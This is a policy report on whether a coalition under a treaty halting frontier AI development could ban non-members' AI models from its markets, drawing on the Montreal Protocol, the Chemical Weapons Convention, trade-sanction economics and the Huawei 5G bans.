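# Barring AI models and services made outside a halt agreement from member states' markets

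## What would it mean to close a market to AI made outside a halt agreement?

A halt agreement is a treaty under which states stop developing artificial intelligence beyond an agreed limit but keep using safer AI. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several. Some drafts would let member states (the coalition) ban AI products from non-member states. Such a market ban would forbid anyone to sell, offer or deploy non-members' AI inside the coalition.

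A halt agreement could set its limit in various ways, such as by capping training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes such a cap. MIRI is a US nonprofit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and requires inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost two years on the same chips, so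 only developers with much larger clusters come near the limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

Members would keep using AI because the draft restricts making more powerful models but largely leaves running existing ones alone. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that already exceed their limit, and people could keep using those. The draft also allows exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology. Models under the limit might also improve. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers under a compute cap could still benefit from better data and algorithms, although Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms too. Either way, the coalition would still have many customers with money to spend on whichever model works best.

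The treaty would not bind non-members. Finke imagines an agreement among the NATO states and China, with a few outsiders still able to build advanced AI on a smaller scale. The politics of late 2026 suggest a much larger group of non-members. In September, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries jointly declared that humans must keep control of AI, and in the same week President Trump rejected the idea of governing AI internationally, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a release from the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank. Days earlier, Trump had turned down an industry proposal to slow down, while President Xi promoted a China-led open-source AI network to developing economies, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

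The scale of the ban depends heavily on which countries join. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition. A ban would then affect only a handful of minor suppliers. A coalition without either country would be banning most of the world's best models, and its members could not easily replace them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States and China across the whole range of AI technology.

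### Four ways in

AI mostly crosses borders as text on a screen or as a file, not as goods that customs officers can intercept. A ban therefore has to specify who must stop doing what.

In a hypothetical case, a firm in a non-member state trains a model called Larch after the halt agreement takes effect, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times the limit. The firm then has the model's weights, the hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusted and that determine how Larch answers questions. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

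Most people would use Larch through a **consumer app**. A student in a member state installs it on a phone or opens a website, while the weights stay on the developer's servers abroad. The member state could order the developer to close accounts on its territory, app stores to remove the app, and payment firms to stop collecting subscriptions. It could also forbid people to use Larch, but enforcing a ban on millions of users would be harder than enforcing an order to two or three app stores.

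Businesses would more often use an **API**, a paid connection through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. For example, an insurer's claims system might send each letter to Larch and get back a summary, without going through an app store. The state could order the developer to cut the connection, the insurer to stop sending letters, and any cloud company that resells access to Larch to stop offering it. An inspector could check the insurer's contracts and invoices. Since the weights have never left the developer's servers, a developer that obeys can end the supply in an afternoon.

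That stops being true once the developer publishes the **weights for download** and Larch becomes an open-weight model, as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are. The developer can delete its own copy, and the website that hosts the file can take down the page, but other people will still have their copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The useful orders therefore go to those inside the coalition who run Larch: cloud hosts that run it for their customers (rehosting), companies that run it on their own machines, and individuals with a powerful computer at home. Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty cannot prevent the use of open-weight models already in circulation, and they would settle for stopping large modifications.

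Modification comes in several kinds, and each produces what is here called a derivative model:

- Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. The insurer might train Larch on 50,000 old claims so that it learns the company's categories. Fine-tuning can also strip out the safeguards a developer built in.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Somebody could average a version of Larch tuned for legal work with a version tuned for German, and hope for a model that handles German contracts.
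- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A start-up puts a million questions to Larch and trains a small model of its own to give the same answers. It needs no weights for this; an API account is enough.

Finally, Larch can arrive **inside another firm's product**. For example, a software company could build it into an accounting package, using either the API or the downloaded weights. The state could order the company to replace Larch with a lawful model, sellers to withdraw the versions that contain it, and business users to stop running them. But a bakery that does its books with the package may not know it contains Larch, so an order to the bakery achieves little unless the software company must disclose which model it uses.

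European law already treats these forms of supply together. The EU's AI Act regulates models that developers place on the Union market, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains as first making a model available there, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service, integration into an application or some other means. Internal use can also count, such as when a company relies on the model for a process essential to a service it sells. The law firm Freshfields includes both free and paid supply, and also lists physical copies and copies on a customer's own servers. The duties fall on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under their own name, including firms established outside the EU. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the Commission's examples of a provider include a person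 who uploads a model to an online repository.

A coalition could borrow much of this vocabulary, with some changes. The Act focuses on when a model is first made available, whereas a ban would also have to cover continuing supply and would need a rule for foreign models already in use when it starts. For comparison, the Act gave models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply. The Act concerns supply in the course of a commercial activity, so it is unclear whether it covers a hobbyist who passes the weights to a friend. The Commission's reading also does not bind the courts.

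### How a ban differs from export controls and sanctions

Export controls govern what leaves the coalition. American law, for example, lets the government control the export, re-export, transit and transfer of selected goods and technologies, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. Members would use such controls to deny Larch's developer inputs, above all AI chips and the machines that make them. *Article VI* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, permits sales of both to members only.

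Financial sanctions cut off a developer's access to money, either by freezing its assets or by barring a state's banks and investors from dealing with it. *Article XII* of the same draft lists economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans among the steps states should normally try before taking stronger action against anyone moving toward superintelligence.

A market ban alone cuts Larch's developer off from customers inside the coalition, but leaves it with its chips, its bank accounts and every customer outside. A ban can also take effect at a different time from sanctions. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that starts without the superpowers. Its import restrictions apply to all non-members, while targeted sanctions and embargoes follow only when somebody pursues more dangerous research.

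A market ban overlaps with sanctions and chip controls. A sanction that forbids payments to the developer would end subscriptions and API contracts about as surely as a market ban, but it would not stop the free download. Chip controls can also reduce the supply of foreign services. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the Scher draft, argues that a country short of chips could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost, so the Larch app might be slow or expensive even without a ban. Published weights avoid this problem because a cloud host in a member state can run Larch on the coalition's own chips.

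### What the ban is for

A market ban can serve three purposes, and the MIRI team's case for a halt agreement contains grounds for each.

The most obvious purpose is to keep dangerous models out. If a non-member's developer builds a model more capable than any available in the coalition, running it in member states adds risk. Larch, for example, might help a criminal write malicious software that no lawful model could produce. Keeping such models out has some value, but less than it seems. The MIRI team also holds that a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, and barring Larch's successor from phones in Lisbon would not stop it from escaping control in the country where it was trained.

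A ban can also protect members' own firms. They would bear the costs of monitoring and compliance, and foreign rivals without those costs can charge less. The MIRI team is as concerned about the political effects as about lost profits, because firms that expect to lose customers this way will lobby their governments against joining.

Another purpose of closing the market is to put pressure on countries outside the agreement. The MIRI team wants staying outside to be economically costly, and sees import bans on non-members' AI services as one straightforward way to achieve this. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* adds that each new member enlarges the closed market and so raises the cost for those still outside. For a treaty meant to stop superintelligence everywhere, pressure is the most important purpose, because only pressure could change what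 laboratories abroad do.

These purposes call for different designs. If the coalition bans only models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, Larch is kept out. But its developer can still sell a smaller version trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and no inspector on site, while a member's firm working at the same scale has to wait for approval and submit its code and data. The developer can therefore keep undercutting members' firms, and its government loses little by refusing to sign.

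If the coalition bans all AI from non-members, it keeps out the smaller sibling and puts the most revenue at stake. But it also keeps out a harmless translation tool, and it still admits a model that a member's own firm distilled from Larch, unless the rule covers derivative models.

The form of supply also matters, because the one that earns the developer the most isn't necessarily the most dangerous. To reduce the developer's income, the coalition would target subscriptions and API contracts. Banning free downloads would add little pressure, since they earn the developer little directly, yet a downloaded copy of Larch with its safeguards removed may be the most dangerous version. A 40% tariff on foreign AI services would help domestic firms and cost the developer some sales, but anyone willing to pay could still use Larch.

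Some proposals would exclude companies for their conduct, regardless of where they are located. Aguirre wants every country to shut out companies that cannot comply with basic safety requirements. This gives developers everywhere a reason to comply. But a firm in a non-member state that meets the requirements keeps its customers, so its government has one less reason to join the agreement.

The purposes conflict again if the pressure works and Larch's home state signs, expecting the coalition's market to open to its firms. Larch is still thirty times over the limit. Scher and colleagues would allow the use of models that predate their agreement, but Larch was made afterwards, in a state that had not yet accepted any limit. Admitting Larch would give every remaining non-member a reason to train the largest model it can before signing, while excluding it would deny the new member much of what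 it joined for.

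## Who has proposed such a ban, and what do earlier treaties show?

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* gives a market ban a larger role than other proposals do. Besides restricting imports, its proposed agreement would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members. It would take effect once its members account for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would narrowly exceed both thresholds. Until then signatories would have no obligations, so a government could sign early without provoking the United States or China, and without taking on the burdens of a coalition too small to have any influence.

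The plan then relies on more markets closing until one superpower joins because doing so would badly weaken the other. The last holdouts would then face economic isolation. The proposal concedes that this could fail if it starts late, because a government that thinks superintelligence is close, and expects total victory from it, may accept enormous temporary losses.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team also favours import bans and pairs them with incentives. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer members would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs.

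But the team's own draft agreement contains no such ban. Scher and colleagues suggest in their commentary that, besides withholding chips and chip-making machines, members could stop non-members from renting chips or using members' models through an API. These are all limits on exports. The draft covers imports only through the "trade restrictions" that Article XII lists among its milder steps, and that article requires credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence or is about to. Larch's developer would meet this test, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training over the limit aims at superintelligence, but a non-member whose firms train only small models would not. Even against Larch, the article allows members to act but doesn't require them to.

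Article VIII forbids members to fund prohibited research. Applying it to a Larch subscription, on the grounds that the fee helps pay for Larch's successor, would stretch the text a long way. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, has the same gap. A halt agreement that followed the team's advice on imports would need a new article.

An older proposal, by Trager and eleven co-authors (2023), would restrict more trade. An International AI Organization would certify states, rather than firms or AI projects, for compliance with shared standards. States would enforce the standards by refusing goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified states. One model for the scheme is the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and so makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. In *Proposing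 an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack expect national and regional rules to fall short without international coordination.

Their scheme sets standards for civilian AI rather than halting it, but a halt agreement could borrow the import rule. A certificate would then mean that a state enforces the limit, and a member that stopped enforcing it could lose the certificate. The word "goods" would make the rule hard to apply. If a carmaker in an uncertified country designed a gearbox with Larch's help, the rule would seem to cover the car, but no customs officer could tell by looking at it. Negotiators faced much the same problem with chemicals in the 1980s.

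### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At the time, manufacturers put CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronics. Article 4, which governs trade with countries outside the treaty, is the closest precedent for a market ban on AI. The table gives the article's original paragraphs, except for the export rule, which it gives as members tightened it in 1990.

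| Paragraph | Rule for members | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, from 1990 | Bar Larch itself, as an app, an API or weights |
| 2 | Ban exports of the chemicals to non-members, from 1993 | Stop selling members' AI services to non-members |
| 3 | List products that contain the chemicals, then ban their import from non-members | Bar an accounting package with Larch inside |
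| 4 | Decide whether a ban on products made with the chemicals, but not containing them, is feasible | Bar a car that engineers designed with Larch |
| 5 and 6 | Discourage exports of the relevant technology; give no new subsidies, credits or guarantees for exports that help non-members make the chemicals | Withhold chips, chip-making machines and finance |
| 7 | Exempt technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals from paragraphs 5 and 6 | Exempt tools for AI safety and monitoring |
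| 8 | Allow imports from a non-member if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies | Admit AI from a state that observes the limit without signing |

The product list under paragraph 3 was short, and an official could recognise most of the items on it, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulation panels. Nobody could recognise Larch inside an accounting package in the same way.

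In 1993 the members decided that the ban in paragraph 4 was not feasible. A factory could, for example, wash a circuit board in CFC solvent, which would evaporate long before the board reached a port, so an importing country would have had little evidence except the manufacturer's paperwork. Goods made with Larch's help would be even harder to identify, because almost any office job can involve a chatbot.

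Trager's scheme partly avoids this problem. If a state had to bar uncertified AI at home to keep its certificate, importers could presume that its goods were made without uncertified AI, and would only have to check where a product came from. For goods from uncertified states, members would have to either take the exporter's word or presume that all of them were made with uncertified AI. The second option amounts to a general trade embargo.

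A rule like paragraph 8 would be useful in a halt agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic status complicates signing treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow the agreement without joining, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A ban based strictly on membership would exclude Taiwanese AI along with Larch.

The Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, a first for a treaty of this kind. The best evidence that the trade rules in Article 4 persuaded countries to join is South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992, the year before the ban on listed products took effect. Duncan Brack, in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), counts the threat to South Korea's exports among its reasons for joining.

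The trade threat explains less about why China and India joined. Both held out until richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs of switching. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By then chemical companies were also bringing substitutes to market. Because the fund, the trade threat and the substitutes all arrived within a few years, nobody can say with much confidence how many countries Article 4 brought in by itself. It probably did most to bring in exporters like South Korea.

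### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The middle-powers proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT as precedents for its trade restrictions. The NPT is a poor precedent for an import ban because it sets conditions on the nuclear material and equipment that members supply to others, but does not stop members from buying from non-members.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does restrict purchases. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, with a different rule for trade with non-members in each:

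- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. Members may transfer them only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Schedule 2 covers ingredients for weapons that industry uses in modest amounts. Since April 2000 members may neither sell these to non-members nor buy from them.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. Members may sell these to a non-member if its government certifies what they are for and promises not to pass them on.

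The trade rules are therefore strictest where the trade is worth the least. AI is different because the most capable models are often both the most dangerous and the most commercially valuable.

The Schedule 2 rule gave the American chemical industry a reason to support the treaty. Its trade association warned that staying outside could cost up to $600 million a year in exports, and the United States ratified four days before the Convention came into force. The MIRI team fears that AI firms will instead lobby their governments to stay out of a halt agreement. But the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, so it gave up little military capability by joining.

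More than 190 states now belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but pressure from its trade restrictions has limits. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out for security reasons, despite more than 25 years of restrictions on a few chemicals. Syria joined in 2013, but under threat of American air strikes.

### Why a threat can bring everyone in

Economists have a fairly simple account of how trade rules can lead more states to join a treaty. Suppose ten identical states are deciding whether to halt. A state that halts loses 6 units in profits and military advantage. Each halt makes the world safer, which is worth 1 unit to every state, including the one that halts. If all ten halt, each gets 10 − 6 = 4, compared with 0 if none do. But a state that stays out while the other nine halt gets 9, so every state would rather let the others halt.

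With a market ban added, a non-member loses sales worth 1 unit in each member's market, and a member loses 0.2 units for every non-member whose AI it gives up.

| Other states already in | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −6.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 1 | −5.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Without the ban, staying out is always better. With it, joining pays as soon as six other states are in. In general, if *k* of the other *n* − 1 states have joined, joining pays when

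*b* + *sk* > *c* + *m*(*n* − 1 − *k*)

where *b* is what a state gains from its own halt, *s* the sales it would lose in each closed market, *c* the cost of halting, and *m* the cost of doing without one non-member's AI.

The example has two stable outcomes, in which either all the states join or none do. The ban alone does not determine which one they reach, but a minimum participation rule can. If the treaty binds nobody until seven states have ratified it, a state that ratifies too early loses nothing, and one that ratifies seventh or later gains.

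Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, developed this argument more fully in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997). He showed that a credible threat to restrict trade can sustain full cooperation, in which case nobody has to carry it out. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he applied the idea to the Montreal Protocol, where Article 4 supplied the threat. The Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states or regional blocs with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, so no country would have to restrict trade while most of the world's market was outside the treaty. The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. If they kept buying CFCs from abroad, production would move there.

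William Nordhaus modelled a similar scheme in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a flat tariff on all goods from non-members. Without the tariff, his model of 15 world regions produced no stable club that cut emissions by much. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, tariffs of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff, the highest he tried, left some regions outside. A club that demands more of its members has to penalise outsiders more heavily, and a halt to frontier AI demands a great deal.

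Nordhaus chose a flat tariff over a charge on the carbon in each product because carbon is hard to measure and only a small part of most countries' emissions comes from producing exports. A ban confined to AI services resembles the carbon charge he rejected because it puts only one industry's foreign sales at risk, while his tariff would apply to everything a country exports. Trager's rule on goods would put more trade at risk because it covers many more products, which would also make it difficult to administer.

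### Which assumptions hold for AI

The middle-powers agreement would take effect once its members produce a fifth of world output. In the example, that corresponds roughly to two states out of ten, and each would get −5.6, far worse than staying out. But most real middle powers train no frontier models, so they would lose much less than 6 units from a halt. Starting at 20% is therefore less risky than in the example.

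A country that sells no AI abroad loses nothing when other countries ban its AI, so its *s* in the formula is close to zero. The ban still affects its decision through *m*, because joining means giving up the foreign models it uses. For most middle powers, an import ban is therefore a reason to stay out, and it cannot drive the snowball effect the proposal describes. Chip controls are more promising for that purpose. The MIRI team points out that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced lithography, and that two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could offer members hardware that outsiders would struggle to get.

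The size of *m* depends on the available substitutes. Countries that gave up imported CFCs could soon buy other refrigerants. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht considers middle powers exceedingly unlikely to develop their own frontier AI because they lack enough capital, energy, chips and talent, and advises them to secure imports instead. Brookings suggests that they commit to buying from one another's developers, which would give those firms reliable customers and revenue. This could eventually lower the cost of a ban, but Brookings warns of long development timelines. If *m* rises from 0.2 to 1 in the example, joining is worthwhile only once eight other states have joined, instead of six.

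The ban puts the most pressure on the countries that sell frontier AI, above all the United States and China. Whether that is enough to make them join depends on whether their lost sales outweigh what they expect to gain from continuing. In the example, if an outsider loses 0.5 units for each closed market instead of 1, the tenth state stays out even after the other nine close their markets. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from superintelligence would also put *c* far above 6.

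Barrett's and Nordhaus's models also assume that every country's effort counts, since a ton of carbon that one country saves helps the climate whatever its neighbours do. The MIRI team argues that AI is different, because a single reckless project could cancel out everyone else's restraint. Governments that agree with this have less reason to free-ride. If nine states have halted, the tenth gains little by building an AI that it expects to kill its own citizens. Such a government mostly needs to know that the others are not cheating, and inspections help with that more than a market ban does. A government that doubts the danger sees no benefit in halting, so trade pressure would have to outweigh everything it would give up by halting.

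Retaliation is another weak point. Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate, and that states would first change trade law to allow his tariff. The United States was among the sponsors of the Montreal Protocol, but a coalition of middle powers would be closing its markets to American and Chinese firms. The US or Chinese government could threaten members one at a time, with tariffs or by cutting off services they depend on. Harsh penalties for leaving the coalition might keep some members from quitting, but they would also make governments slower to sign.

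Most of these problems would shrink if the United States and China led the coalition, as Scher and colleagues intend, though there would then be little foreign AI left to ban. Almost every other country with many advanced chips depends heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so the coalition could threaten to restrict far more than AI sales.

For a coalition without the superpowers, the Montreal Protocol suggests a better threshold than 20% of output and population. Its threshold was based on consumption of the chemicals themselves, which was also a rough measure of how much trade members could cut off. The equivalent for AI would be a share of world spending on AI services. The Protocol's two-thirds share is probably out of reach without the United States or China, and a lower one would leave developers with most of their customers. The coalition would also need to move faster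 than the Protocol, whose ban on listed products began almost six years after the first countries signed, because the middle-powers plan depends on acting before either superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.

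## What happened when allied states shut Huawei out of their 5G networks?

From 2018 onwards, the United States and many of its allies kept Huawei, the Chinese company that is the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment, out of their 5G mobile networks. Each government decided for itself, under its own law. This is the closest recent case to a market ban on AI, and it gives some idea of how quickly allies follow one another without a treaty and how much it harms a firm when rich countries stop buying from it.

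China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. Western governments feared that Beijing could order Huawei, or its smaller Chinese rival ZTE, to spy through a network or shut it down. Huawei said it would never do this. Much of the argument was then about which parts of a network needed protection. The core routes traffic and checks who is a subscriber, while the radio access network consists of the antennas and base stations that phones connect to. Some governments thought it was enough to protect the core, while others wanted Huawei out of both.

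### Five governments, five legal forms

| Who | When | Legal form | What operators had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | August 2018 | Security guidance under existing telecoms law | Avoid 5G suppliers likely to take orders from a foreign government |
| United States | 2018 to 2022 | A ban on federal purchases, then on using federal subsidies for the equipment, then on approving new models | Remove existing equipment, if they were small carriers that took subsidies |
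| European Union | January 2020 | A voluntary "toolbox" for member states | Nothing, unless their own government acted |
| Britain | July 2020 | A government decision, which became a legal order in 2022 | Stop buying after 2020 and clear Huawei out of 5G by the end of 2027 |
| Germany | July 2024 | Contracts between the government and three operators | Clear the core by the end of 2026 and replace the software that manages the antennas by the end of 2029 |

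Australia's guidance did not name Huawei or China, but Huawei announced the same day that it could no longer supply 5G equipment there. Britain reached the same position 23 months after Australia, Canada almost four years after and Germany almost six. German operators could still keep their Chinese antennas, as long as other companies' software controlled them.

The United States also restricted Huawei's supplies. In May 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a licence, and in 2020 it extended the controls to foreign factories that make chips with American tools. The case is hard to interpret largely because these export controls coincided with the 5G bans.

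### What moved the hesitant allies

American pressure on its own moved allied governments slowly. In March 2019 the US ambassador in Berlin warned the German government that Washington might share less intelligence if Huawei built German networks, but Germany took more than five years to act. Britain heard similar warnings, and in January 2020 it decided to keep Huawei out of the core of its 5G networks but allow it to supply up to 35% of the rest.

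Six months later Britain reversed that decision and barred Huawei from its 5G networks. The government's main stated reason was the new American export control on chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had inspected Huawei's equipment for years, concluded that Huawei would now have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar components, and that the centre could no longer vouch for them. A revolt by Conservative members of parliament also pushed ministers toward a ban.

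Fear of Chinese retaliation slowed the bans. In December 2019 China's ambassador to Germany said that excluding Huawei would have consequences, and he brought up the millions of German cars sold in China. Sweden's regulator barred Huawei and ZTE in October 2020, even though Ericsson, the Swedish firm that stood to gain most, publicly objected. The next year Ericsson's share of the main 5G tender in China fell to about 2%, from 11% in the previous round, while Huawei won around 60%. Nordhaus's model leaves out this kind of retaliation.

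The EU toolbox let each state decide how to weigh these pressures. By June 2023, nearly three and a half years after the toolbox appeared, the Commission found that 24 of the 27 member states had passed or were preparing laws to restrict risky suppliers, but only ten had restricted any. The Commission then named Huawei and ZTE, endorsed the concerns about them and urged the hesitant states to act, as CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* recounts. Progress since then has been uneven. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long campaigned against Chinese equipment, estimates that at the start of 2026 high-risk suppliers had made about 30% of Europe's installed 5G hardware, according to NTD's *EU Cybersecurity Reform Marks Strategic Shift in Approach to Chinese Technology*. In Germany, Chinese firms had supplied about 59% of the antennas.

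### The EU's attempt at a binding rule

In January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the voluntary approach with law. Its revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would let the Commission designate a foreign country as a source of digital risk, then treat suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk and exclude them from essential infrastructure. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from the publication of a supplier list to remove those suppliers' components from their most important systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

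National governments have been trying to weaken the proposal ever since. By May, several had asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU has the power to do this, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Governments also want a deadline that varies with the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. The European Parliament instead favours a two-year deadline, while Spain asked for four years, as El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported in September.

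Then, in late November, the governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, but kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*). The law has not passed. In *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026), DLA Piper considered adoption more likely in 2027 than in 2026.

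This is discouraging for a halt agreement, because a ban on non-members' AI bars suppliers based on where they come from, which 27 governments have just declined to do. Acting as a bloc ought to protect each of them from being singled out for reprisals, but they were still afraid. However, they kept most of the practical power. A coalition worried about retaliation could also list companies instead of countries, though this would put less pressure on the companies' home governments.

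### The price of removal

Australia shut Huawei out before the country's operators had built their 5G networks, so they had little 5G equipment to remove. The mobile market still lost some competition. TPG, which was building a fourth national mobile network with Huawei's equipment, abandoned the project in January 2019 and blamed the ban.

The United States acted only after Huawei equipment was already in its networks. A congressional committee had warned about Huawei in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap. In March 2020 Congress told subsidised carriers to remove it and promised to pay them back, and it later set aside $1.9 billion. The carriers' approved costs came to $4.98 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission could pay only about 40 cents on the dollar, and many carriers left the work unfinished. Congress let the agency borrow the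 missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, almost five years after ordering the removal. All of this money went on a small part of the American network, since the big national carriers had hardly any Huawei equipment.

Britain's government estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Seventeen chief executives of telecoms operators estimated that the EU's proposal would cost up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026), though they have an incentive to estimate high. The two figures are not comparable, because the EU's proposal also covers networks other than 5G, such as fibre-optic networks, according to BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*.

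The cost of removing Huawei equipment depends heavily on how much time operators are given. They replace radio equipment every decade or so anyway, so if a government bans new purchases at once but allows seven years for removal, as Britain did, the cost is mostly that of replacing equipment early.

### What happened to Huawei

The table gives Huawei's revenue and research spending in billions of yuan. A billion yuan was worth about $143 million at the end of 2025.

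| Year | Revenue | Research and development | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 131.7 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 141.9 | 16% |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 142.7 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 161.5 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 164.7 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 179.7 | 21% |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 192.3 | 22% |
| First half of 2026 | 467.8 | 121.4 | 26% |

Huawei's revenue kept rising for two years after Australia's decision, fell by 29% in 2021, and had almost recovered by 2025. The lost 5G markets explain little of the fall. The company's *Annual Report 2021* attributes it mainly to the consumer business, which sells phones, and describes sales to network operators as stable, although they fell by 7%. Consumer revenue halved, from 483 to 243 billion yuan, which accounts for about 94% of the total decline.

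Huawei's phones failed because of the export controls. In September 2020 Huawei lost access to the factories that made its advanced chips, and two months later it sold its Honor phone brand, which it could no longer supply. It had already lost Google's apps in 2019, which made its phones hard to sell outside China, as Fortune (2020) reported. Closing the American market had little effect by comparison. The United States had only ever brought in a tiny share of Huawei's revenue, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei’s Revenue Hits Record $122 Billion in 2019 Despite U.S. Ban*. Huawei's revenue in the Americas grew by 9.6% in 2019 even though it stopped doing business in the United States that year, according to KrASIA's *Huawei reports 19.1% revenue growth in 2019*.

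ZTE's experience fits the view that losing access to chips caused most of Huawei's decline. Most of the governments that shut Huawei out of 5G also shut out ZTE, but ZTE had settled its own dispute with Washington in 2018 and could still buy American chips. Its revenue grew by about 13% in 2021, while Huawei's fell sharply. The comparison is rough, because ZTE had less business to lose in Europe and probably picked up some of Huawei's customers elsewhere.

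The bans had a slower effect, which shows up in sales by region. The figures below, in billions of yuan, come from Converge Digest's *Huawei reports robust 2019 revenue up* (2020) and *Huawei's 2020 domestic revenue rose 15.4%*, and from TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*.

| Region | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 | Change, 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 506.7 | 584.9 | 616.2 | +22% |
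| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 206.0 | 180.8 | 161.4 | −22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | 70.5 | 64.4 | 50.1 | −29% |
| Americas | 52.5 | 39.6 | 37.2 | −29% |

If the bans caused the entire fall in Huawei's revenue in the region that includes Europe, they cost it 45 billion yuan a year, or about 5% of its 2019 revenue. The true figure could be lower, because these totals include phones and because most of the Middle East and Africa never banned Huawei. It could also be higher, because without the bans Huawei might have sold far more 5G equipment in Europe than it had sold of the previous generation. Huawei doesn't publish its network sales by country, so nobody outside the company can settle this. Britain's losses are also hard to attribute to the ban alone, because the sales Huawei lost there resulted from the chip controls as well.

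Huawei's share of the world network market stayed at roughly 30% throughout these years, according to the research firm Dell'Oro. Outside China its share was about 18% in 2021, slightly behind Ericsson and Nokia. Huawei dominates the Chinese market, but that market is now shrinking. China's three state operators plan to invest about 260 billion yuan in 2026, down from 353 billion in 2023, according to *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元* (王, 2026). Any attempt to attribute weak network sales after 2023 to foreign bans has to account for this drop in Chinese investment first.

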